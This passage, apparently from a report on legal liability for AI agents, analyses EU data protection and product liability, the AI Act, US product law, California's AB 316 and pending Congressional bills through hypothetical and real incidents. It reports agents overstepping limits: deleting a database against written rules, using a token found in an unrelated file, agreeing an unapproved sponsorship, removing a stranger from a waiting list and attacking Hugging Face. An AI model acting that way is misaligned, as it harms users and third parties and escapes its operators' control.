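The Directive does not cover the leaked addresses, because it leaves leaks to data protection law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the shop is the controller, because it decided to use an agent and for what purpose. The hosted platform is normally its processor. The shop needs a data processing contract with the platform, and not having one is itself a breach of the GDPR. It may not have one if the owner signed up for a personal plan.

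The shop must tell the regulator within 72 hours unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the shop must also tell the customers. A leaked list of names and home addresses may not pose a high risk, but it could if it also shows who owns a €9,000 bicycle.

Customers can claim compensation for financial loss and for non-material harm such as distress. The Court of Justice requires actual damage as well as a breach, but sets no minimum level of seriousness. A well-founded fear that the data will be misused can count as damage. In a 2024 case against the electronics chain MediaMarktSaturn, staff had given one customer's documents to another by mistake. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not count if the recipient never looked at the data. A claim over the shop's email therefore depends largely on whether the stranger opened it.

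The shop has to prove that its security measures were appropriate. It can avoid liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Blaming the agent is unlikely to work. In another 2024 case, against the legal publisher juris, the Court of Justice held that a controller cannot avoid liability just by showing that someone under its authority ignored instructions. That case involved people rather than software, but it would be strange if the shop had a better excuse because a program, rather than an employee, failed to follow its instructions.

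The amounts could be large for a small business. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that €100 might be suitable compensation for people who had lost control of their Facebook data. If all 1,100 customers received that much, the shop would owe €110,000, about 15 times the combined cost of the refunds and the photos. This is close to a worst case, because the Facebook data had appeared on the internet while the shop's list went to one person, and many customers would not bother to claim. A regulator could add a fine, though it should take the shop's size and the limited harm into account.

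The platform may share the liability if it broke a processor's duties or acted against the shop's instructions. As in Davos, there is no settled answer to whether the agent's email was the platform's act or the shop's. Anyone who pays a customer in full can claim part of the money back from others responsible for the damage.

The owner of the photos may also have a claim for damages under data protection law, because accidentally destroying personal data counts as a data breach and family photos contain personal data. The German government notes that such a claim can overlap with product liability but is directed at the controller rather than the manufacturer. The customer could therefore bring it against the shop.

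People who use an agent purely for household purposes are generally exempt from the GDPR, but not if the agent publishes other people's details on a public website.

### Provider or deployer under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, aims to prevent harm through duties and fines, but it gives victims no right to compensation. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Someone who uses an agent for a purely personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer.

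Under the Act, the bicycle shop is a deployer and the hosted platform is a provider. The Act does not class handling refunds as high-risk, so the shop has few duties under it. If the owner tells the same agent to sort job applications, the shop becomes a provider, because selecting job applicants is on the high-risk list and a deployer who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. Someone can also become the provider of an existing high-risk system by putting their own name on it or substantially modifying it.

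A deployer of a high-risk system must follow its instructions for use, assign competent people to supervise it and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A provider must do far more, including managing risks, writing technical documentation and assessing whether the system meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it. A shop owner could take on all these duties by typing one sentence, almost certainly without knowing it.

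The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Once these duties apply, they could also affect compensation claims, because under the product liability rules a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement. The recitals apply this presumption to a product that cannot keep legally required logs.

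### What the withdrawn directive would have changed

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue people and companies for negligence involving AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that the defendant had been careless, the court could also have presumed that the carelessness caused the AI's harmful output. For private users, this presumption would have applied only if they materially interfered with how the system operated, or if they were required and able to determine how it operated and failed to do so. Lawyers would have argued over whether a file of instructions like MJ Rathbun's counted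 as material interference.

Without that directive, negligence remains a matter for national law, which varies widely between countries. Germany's general rule protects interests such as health and property, but usually not against pure economic loss. France's rule is much broader and can cover financial loss. A German customer who sues the shop over the photos may have to argue that deleting files damages property, which is a difficult argument when a cloud company owns the disk. A contract claim may be easier, because German law presumes that a party who broke a contract was at fault unless they prove otherwise.

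In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while centre-right members argued that the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house. The new product liability rules already treat AI software much like a charger when it causes physical damage, so for that kind of harm the comparison supports her case less than it seems to. The centre-right's argument has a bigger gap, since the AI Act compensates nobody. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed debate to recent incidents involving agents. The product liability rules don't cover most of the losses from such incidents, so a new law could help the victims.

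### The United Kingdom

Britain still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European directive. The Act covers goods and electricity, but it is doubtful whether it covers software supplied without a physical object. It compensates people for injury and for more than £275 of damage to private property, but has no separate rule for lost data. A British customer whose photos disappeared would therefore probably have to rely on contract, negligence or data protection law. In 2025 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, began a review of product liability that includes digital products and AI. Northern Ireland, however, must implement the new Directive by 9 December 2026, according to *Transposition Time*, an update from the law firm CMS.

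## American law: product claims, California's AB 316 and the bills in Congress

The European Directive defines software as a product, but the United States has no such rule. Product liability there is mostly state law that judges have built up case by case. Someone who sues over an agent must usually first persuade a judge that the agent is a product. If the judge disagrees, the claimant has to rely on contract or negligence.

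### Three kinds of defect

American courts generally recognise three kinds of product defect. Many courts follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which comes from the same body of lawyers as the Restatement of Agency.

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, as when one bicycle in a thousand leaves the factory with a cracked fork. The maker is liable however careful it was.
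- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and the product is not reasonably safe without it.
- A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

Only the rule on manufacturing defects is fully strict. In design cases, courts usually weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk, much as they do in negligence cases. California also lets a claimant win by showing that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, but consumers may not yet have settled expectations of agents.

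Manufacturing defects are rare in software because every copy is the same. If an agent handles a refund correctly on Monday and wrongly on Thursday, a claimant could argue that it has departed from its design. The maker would answer that variable output is part of the design.

A design claim suits the deletion cases better. When the PocketOS agent instantly deleted a database, Railway's dashboard already had a 48-hour delay on deletions, so a plaintiff could point to a working alternative design. Federal courts do not accept a later repair as proof of a defect, but this design existed before the accident.

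### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on AI as a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead.

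The judge separated the app from the ideas it conveyed. Courts don't generally treat words, images or ideas as products, and they have rejected product claims over the content of violent video games. But in 2022 a Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product after a Lyft driver hit somebody, because the plaintiff claimed the app's design had distracted the driver. Garcia could likewise bring product claims over Character.AI's failure to check users' ages, its lack of a way to report problems and its use of human mannerisms, but not over the ideas in the conversations.

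That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, which does its harm through conversation. An agent that deletes a photo archive is an easier case, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone reading or believing what the agent says. The distinction would matter more to Heyneman or Shambaugh, since the agents in their cases did harm by sending or publishing words. The judge was also not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

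Warning claims look hard for lay builders to win. Under Florida law, as the judge set it out, people cannot blame an injury on the wording of a product's warning if they did not read it or already knew the risk. A builder's claim could therefore fail because they skipped OpenClaw's security pages, or because they read them carefully and so knew the risk.

*Garcia* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the case ended before a jury or higher court had examined the product claims. The judge had to assume that the allegations were true, and in July 2025 refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, as George Mason University (2026) notes. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

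Other courts have not settled the question. In *K.G.M.*, a California social media case, the court held that the platforms were not products, but the claimants still won on negligence, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve lawsuits over psychological harm from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in those cases as a "software based service", according to the National Law Review. If the court agrees, the product claims fail, but negligence claims could survive, as they did in *K.G.M.*

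### When the model is only a component

Even if an agent is a product, a self-built workflow has several makers. In *Garcia*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied a rule for such products to Google, which Garcia accused of supplying the technology behind the app. The maker of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

1. The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
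2. The component's maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Otherwise, the maker of a sound component is not liable. A company that sells a good electric motor does not have to inspect every machine its customers build around it. The customer knows what the machine is for, and the motor company would need experts in every customer's business to check the machines.

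Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have run without Google's cloud service and specialised chips. The judge considered these allegations enough for the claim to continue. An allegation that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough. The judge also contrasted the case with an older one about car seats, in which the seat company was not a substantial participant even though it had designed the seats with the carmaker. Google told Law360 that it did not create the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

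For agents, the result depends largely on how much of the workflow the model provider supplies.

| Arrangement | Model provider's likely position |
|---|---|
| The provider sells the model, agent platform and connectors as one service | Maker of the finished product |
| A separate hosted platform pays for access to the model | Component maker, liable if the model is defective |
| The provider's engineers also help that platform decide how the agent will use the model | Component maker that may have taken a substantial part in the integration |
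| A builder runs OpenClaw on a paid model | Component maker, liable if the model is defective |

A provider that supplies the model, the platform and the connectors has therefore designed the whole product, not just a component of it. The builder only connects accounts and types an instruction.

The provider has a better argument if the fault lay in a connector that another company wrote. American law often makes sellers liable for defective goods they pass on, and in *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020) a California appeal court applied this rule to Amazon over a laptop battery that another company had sold through its website. Courts in some other states have disagreed with that view of Amazon, and a free directory of connectors is even less like a shop than Amazon's website is.

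Selling access to a model is closer to selling a motor. Providers train their models to use tools, and Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which Yao describes as standardising how agents connect to outside tools and data. But by the reasoning in the car seat case, this probably doesn't amount to taking a substantial part in the integration, because other people decide what the agent can reach. That reasoning wouldn't cover a provider that helped a particular platform choose which actions need no confirmation.

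The rule protects a provider only if the model is sound, and nobody has settled what counts as sound. A claimant could call Opus 4.6's tendency to work around obstacles a defect in the component, which would make the provider's part in the integration irrelevant. Anthropic could reply that persistence is useful in an agent with narrow permissions, and that whoever gave the agent wide access made it dangerous. The claimant's argument is stronger when a model does something no sensible platform operator would want, such as using a token it found in an unrelated file.

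### Misuse, changes and shared fault

Makers generally have to allow for foreseeable misuse. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a drunk driver crashed at over 100 miles an hour when a tyre that was unsafe at that speed came apart. A federal appeal court still upheld liability for inadequate warnings, because buyers of a car marketed for its performance could be expected to drive it fast. Similarly, a platform that advertises agents as working while their owners sleep would struggle to argue that leaving one unsupervised overnight was misuse.

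A maker can have a stronger defence when someone else has changed the product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the machine's maker was not liable for a danger the factory had created. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard to continue, because the maker might have deliberately designed the forklift to work without the guard.

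A builder who rewrites OpenClaw's code to remove a confirmation step resembles the factory. A builder who switches off approvals in the settings is more like the forklift's owner, because the developers supplied that setting. The developers could still argue that the builder was careless to use it.

Most states reduce a claimant's compensation if the claimant was also careless, and many deny it entirely if the claimant was mostly to blame. California has no such cut-off, and since *Daly v. General Motors* (1978) its juries have been able to divide fault in strict liability cases too.

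States also differ on how much each defendant owes when several share the blame. Suppose a jury blames the platform for 50% of a €900 loss, the builder for 30% and the victim for 20%. The victim can recover €720. In California, which makes defendants jointly liable for economic damages, either defendant may have to pay the full €720 and then claim a contribution from the other. In a state where defendants pay only their own shares, the platform owes €450 and the builder €270. If the builder has no money, the victim loses that €270.

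### The bicycle shop in California

American courts generally do not let people recover pure economic loss through product liability or negligence. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court rejected product claims from the charterers of four supertankers whose turbines had damaged only themselves. The Court reasoned that a business could protect itself against a poor product through its contract with the seller.

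The rule can also bar claims by victims who have no contract. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued over lost customers. California's Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims in 2019, partly because there was no sensible limit to the number of people who might lose money from such an accident. The stranger in the gym case could face the same rule, since losing a place on a waiting list is not property damage.

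If the bicycle shop were in California, the rule would probably prevent it from recovering the €6,400 by suing for product liability or negligence, because nobody was hurt and nothing broke. Better evidence that the agent's design was defective would not change this. The shop would then have to rely on its contract with the platform, which caps the claim at €360. It would have a better chance if it could prove that the platform had lied about its safeguards, because the rule generally does not block fraud claims.

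The customer can bring a product claim over the photo archive only if data counts as property, because the agent must have damaged something other than itself. American courts have disagreed about whether it does, mainly in insurance cases. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona treated the loss of a computer company's programming as physical damage. In 2003 a federal appeal court held that customers' data and software were not "tangible property" under America Online's insurance policy. Both decisions interpreted insurance contracts, so neither settles the question for product claims. If a court counted the photos as property, the customer could argue that a delay before deletion was a reasonable alternative design. If it did not, the €900 might be pure economic loss too, and the customer would probably do better to sue the shop.

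The 1,100 leaked addresses would cost the shop far less than in Europe. California's privacy act lets consumers claim fixed sums after some data breaches, but it applies mainly to businesses with revenue above about $26 million or data on at least 100,000 people or households. The right to sue also covers only certain sensitive data, such as a name with a social security number, and not a list of names and home addresses. The customers would need another legal basis, such as a broken promise in the shop's privacy policy, and would have to prove actual harm.

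### What AB 316 removes and what it leaves

None of these rules requires the agent itself to be a wrongdoer. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

That wording covers the model provider, the platform and the builder, with no exception for small businesses, private individuals or people without technical training. The law defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent easily fits this definition. An ordinary spreadsheet formula or IFTTT rule probably does not, because it follows fixed steps and infers nothing.

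The law leaves other defences intact, including evidence on causation and foreseeability. Defendants can also show that somebody else was at fault. If the customer sued the bicycle shop over the photos, the shop could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that:

- a fault in the platform deleted the files, and nothing the shop did contributed
- a reasonable shop owner would not have expected a refund agent to touch the photos
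- the platform should have delayed the deletion
- the customer should have kept another copy.

Under AB 316, a defendant can still dispute foreseeability by arguing that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, but cannot escape responsibility by arguing that the agent did it. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts might exclude all evidence about an AI system's behaviour. Senators clarified the permitted defences in September 2025, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025). A judge will have to look at what the defendant is trying to prove, because the permitted and forbidden arguments may use the same log.

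AB 316 may have little practical effect. The committee's analysis found no example of a defendant winning with the autonomy defence, and its main example of an attempt was Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot. The law also creates no new right to compensation, so a claimant must still prove carelessness, a defect or a broken contract. Yao points out that the law does not specify how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

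AB 316 stops a platform from escaping liability by blaming the agent, which could unfairly leave a lay builder as the only defendant. But the builder can't blame the agent either. It's less clear how the law would affect someone like Heyneman, who lives in San Francisco. If the Davos organisers had sued him there for the sponsorship money, he could probably still have argued that he never agreed to the deal, because that dispute is about whether a contract exists rather than what caused a harm.

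### What the bills in Congress would do to a builder

Congress could replace this patchwork of state law, and three proposals would affect builders in very different ways.

| Proposal | Position in December 2026 | Main effect on a lay builder |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025, apparently without a vote | Liable as a developer after a substantial modification or intentional misuse, and sometimes in place of a missing developer |
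| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, released in October 2026 | Victims could more easily claim from the developer, even a careful one |
| AI AGENT Act | Introduced in the Senate in July 2026 and pending in committee | More protection for customers of registered agents, but possible obstacles for home-made ones |

All three bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. If the AI LEAD Act lapses, it would need a new lead sponsor, because Senator Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who introduced it with Josh Hawley, is retiring.

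The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court, which would end the argument in *Garcia*. It defines an AI system much more broadly than California does. According to the section-by-section summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the definition covers software that facilitates decisions using any "algorithmic or computational methods", so even a spreadsheet that calculates a construction bid might count.

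Under the bill, a deployer is anyone who uses or operates a covered product, even for personal use, so a parent with an agent that watches for school emails would count. Ordinary deployers would not be liable as long as the developer is in court and able to pay. A deployer who substantially modifies the system, or intentionally misuses it contrary to its intended use, would be liable like a developer.

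Connecting accounts and typing instructions should not count as substantially modifying a program designed to be used that way. The misuse rule is more worrying, because a company can describe the intended use narrowly in its terms. Under Microsoft's old "entertainment purposes only" wording for Copilot, almost any serious workflow could have looked like misuse. Courts would need to consider the company's advertising as well as its contract.

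The bill's definition of "developer" creates another risk because it includes a person who "designs" or "owns" a covered product for their own use. Read literally, this could cover someone who designs a workflow but never modifies anything. That would defeat the separate test for deployers, so courts might read the definition more narrowly.

A builder could also be held liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent, is outside the court's jurisdiction or cannot be held liable for some other reason. The builder could then seek repayment from the developer, but that right is worth little if the developer has no money or cannot be found. The rule makes sense for a large company that chooses an obscure foreign supplier, but a shop owner who uses free software made abroad would be far less able to check the developer's finances or pay in its place.

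In return, the shop would gain some protection, because the bill would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability for harm from an AI system. Those terms could include the €360 cap. The bill's summary refers to harm to businesses as well as consumers, but leaves unclear whether a purely financial loss like the €6,400 counts. Senator Marsha Blackburn's broader draft bill would treat deployers in much the same way, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

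Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act focuses on developers. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue them. Since reasonable care would be no defence, the owner of the photos would not have to prove that the developer had failed to take a precaution. The bill would help builders indirectly, because a victim with a good claim against a large company has less reason to pursue a shop.

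Developers would then have a reason to prevent accidents without waiting for courts to decide which precautions are reasonable, but they would also pay for some accidents that a builder could have prevented more cheaply. Letting developers recover part of the payment from a careless builder would reduce that problem. The definition of "developer" also matters a great deal, because including anyone who assembles an agent could make a careful shop owner liable without fault, while including only model providers would miss platforms such as Replit that control what an agent can reach.

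A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, would address part of this problem by treating the developer of an advanced model as its manufacturer unless a third party altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Most lay builders never alter the model, so that exception would rarely apply to them. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and exempt deployers and end users, but it would not cover smaller harms such as lost refunds and photos.

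Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act began as a draft in June 2026 and is now Senate bill 5051. It covers agents that act for people on large online platforms, for example to shop or manage accounts. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Warner's office sets out the duties in the June draft. An agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records for the user. Its provider must take reasonable measures to ensure that the agent meets these duties, and no contract can waive them.

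If the bill had covered negotiations by text, a $31,000 sponsorship that Heyneman had not approved would probably have breached the duty to respect his expectations. But the draft relies on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to enforce the duties, and a penalty would not necessarily repay him. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle when an agent's deal binds the user, or who pays when an agent books a much more expensive hotel than the user expected. The FTC would have to propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government from an agent's "genuine mistake".

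The duties are also owed to the user, not to strangers. The gym agent was loyal to Andrew when it removed somebody else from the waiting list. Its conduct might still violate the bill because it exposed Andrew to legal trouble, but that would protect the person who lost a place only indirectly.

Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the special access that the bill would require large platforms to offer. Davis Wright Tremaine observes that the bill is written for consumers who get their agents from other companies. Someone who assembles an OpenClaw workflow at home may have no registered provider, so a large platform could refuse the agent access. The builder could instead let the agent control an ordinary web browser, which the bill does not address. The registration system might therefore not cover the least supervised agents.

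Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would reach operators as well as developers, but only for hacking, as Graham reported.

### Whether existing law is enough

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build", and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also favours relying on existing liability law, according to Stanciuc. This approach lets courts judge a new kind of accident without waiting for a regulator to foresee it. But existing law often does not make the creators liable, and it would not do so if the bicycle shop tried to recover its refunds.

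FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also wants to use existing government powers. Brinsa reports that Ferguson told an audience in Austin that when AI companies described a system as out of control, the records later showed that it had done what people told it to do. This is a good reason to examine the log before accepting a story about a "rogue" agent. Ferguson's description does not fit every case, since the PocketOS agent broke the firm's written rules.

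Ferguson's earlier decisions suggest that he would not hold a company liable just for selling a powerful tool. In 2024, as an FTC commissioner, he opposed a case against Rytr, whose software could write fake reviews, arguing that the provider of a tool with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the tool to break the law. But he supported a case against DoNotPay for misleading customers about what its AI could do. A case against a platform that advertises guardrails that do not work would look more like the DoNotPay case. Such cases could help lay builders, who rely on these claims because they cannot test the software themselves.

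Law professor Gabriel Weil rightly fears that nobody may be liable for some harmful acts by agents. If the developer and the builder both took reasonable care, an injured stranger may have to bear the loss. Strict liability would fill that gap, but courts may be slow to adopt it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects courts to avoid it if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Without it, claimants would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

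Calo thinks negligence can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security. Negligence may also suit lay builders better than a strict rule that treats everyone in the chain alike, because a court can expect more of a company with thousands of incident reports than of a florist. But few people with a €900 claim can afford to prove what a reasonable AI company would have done.

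Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, believes the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy models should share it if their choices contribute to the harm. She also told Axios that courts do not always need to understand a model to find fault. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer that something was wrong with it. A court could draw a similar inference about an agent that deletes a photo archive while processing refunds. But a failure in a self-built workflow has more possible causes than one in a car, so the court would still need the log to determine whether the problem was a bad model, a missing safeguard or a careless permission.

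California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI built and ran those agents itself, so the case may reveal little about how courts would divide responsibility between an AI company and a lay builder.
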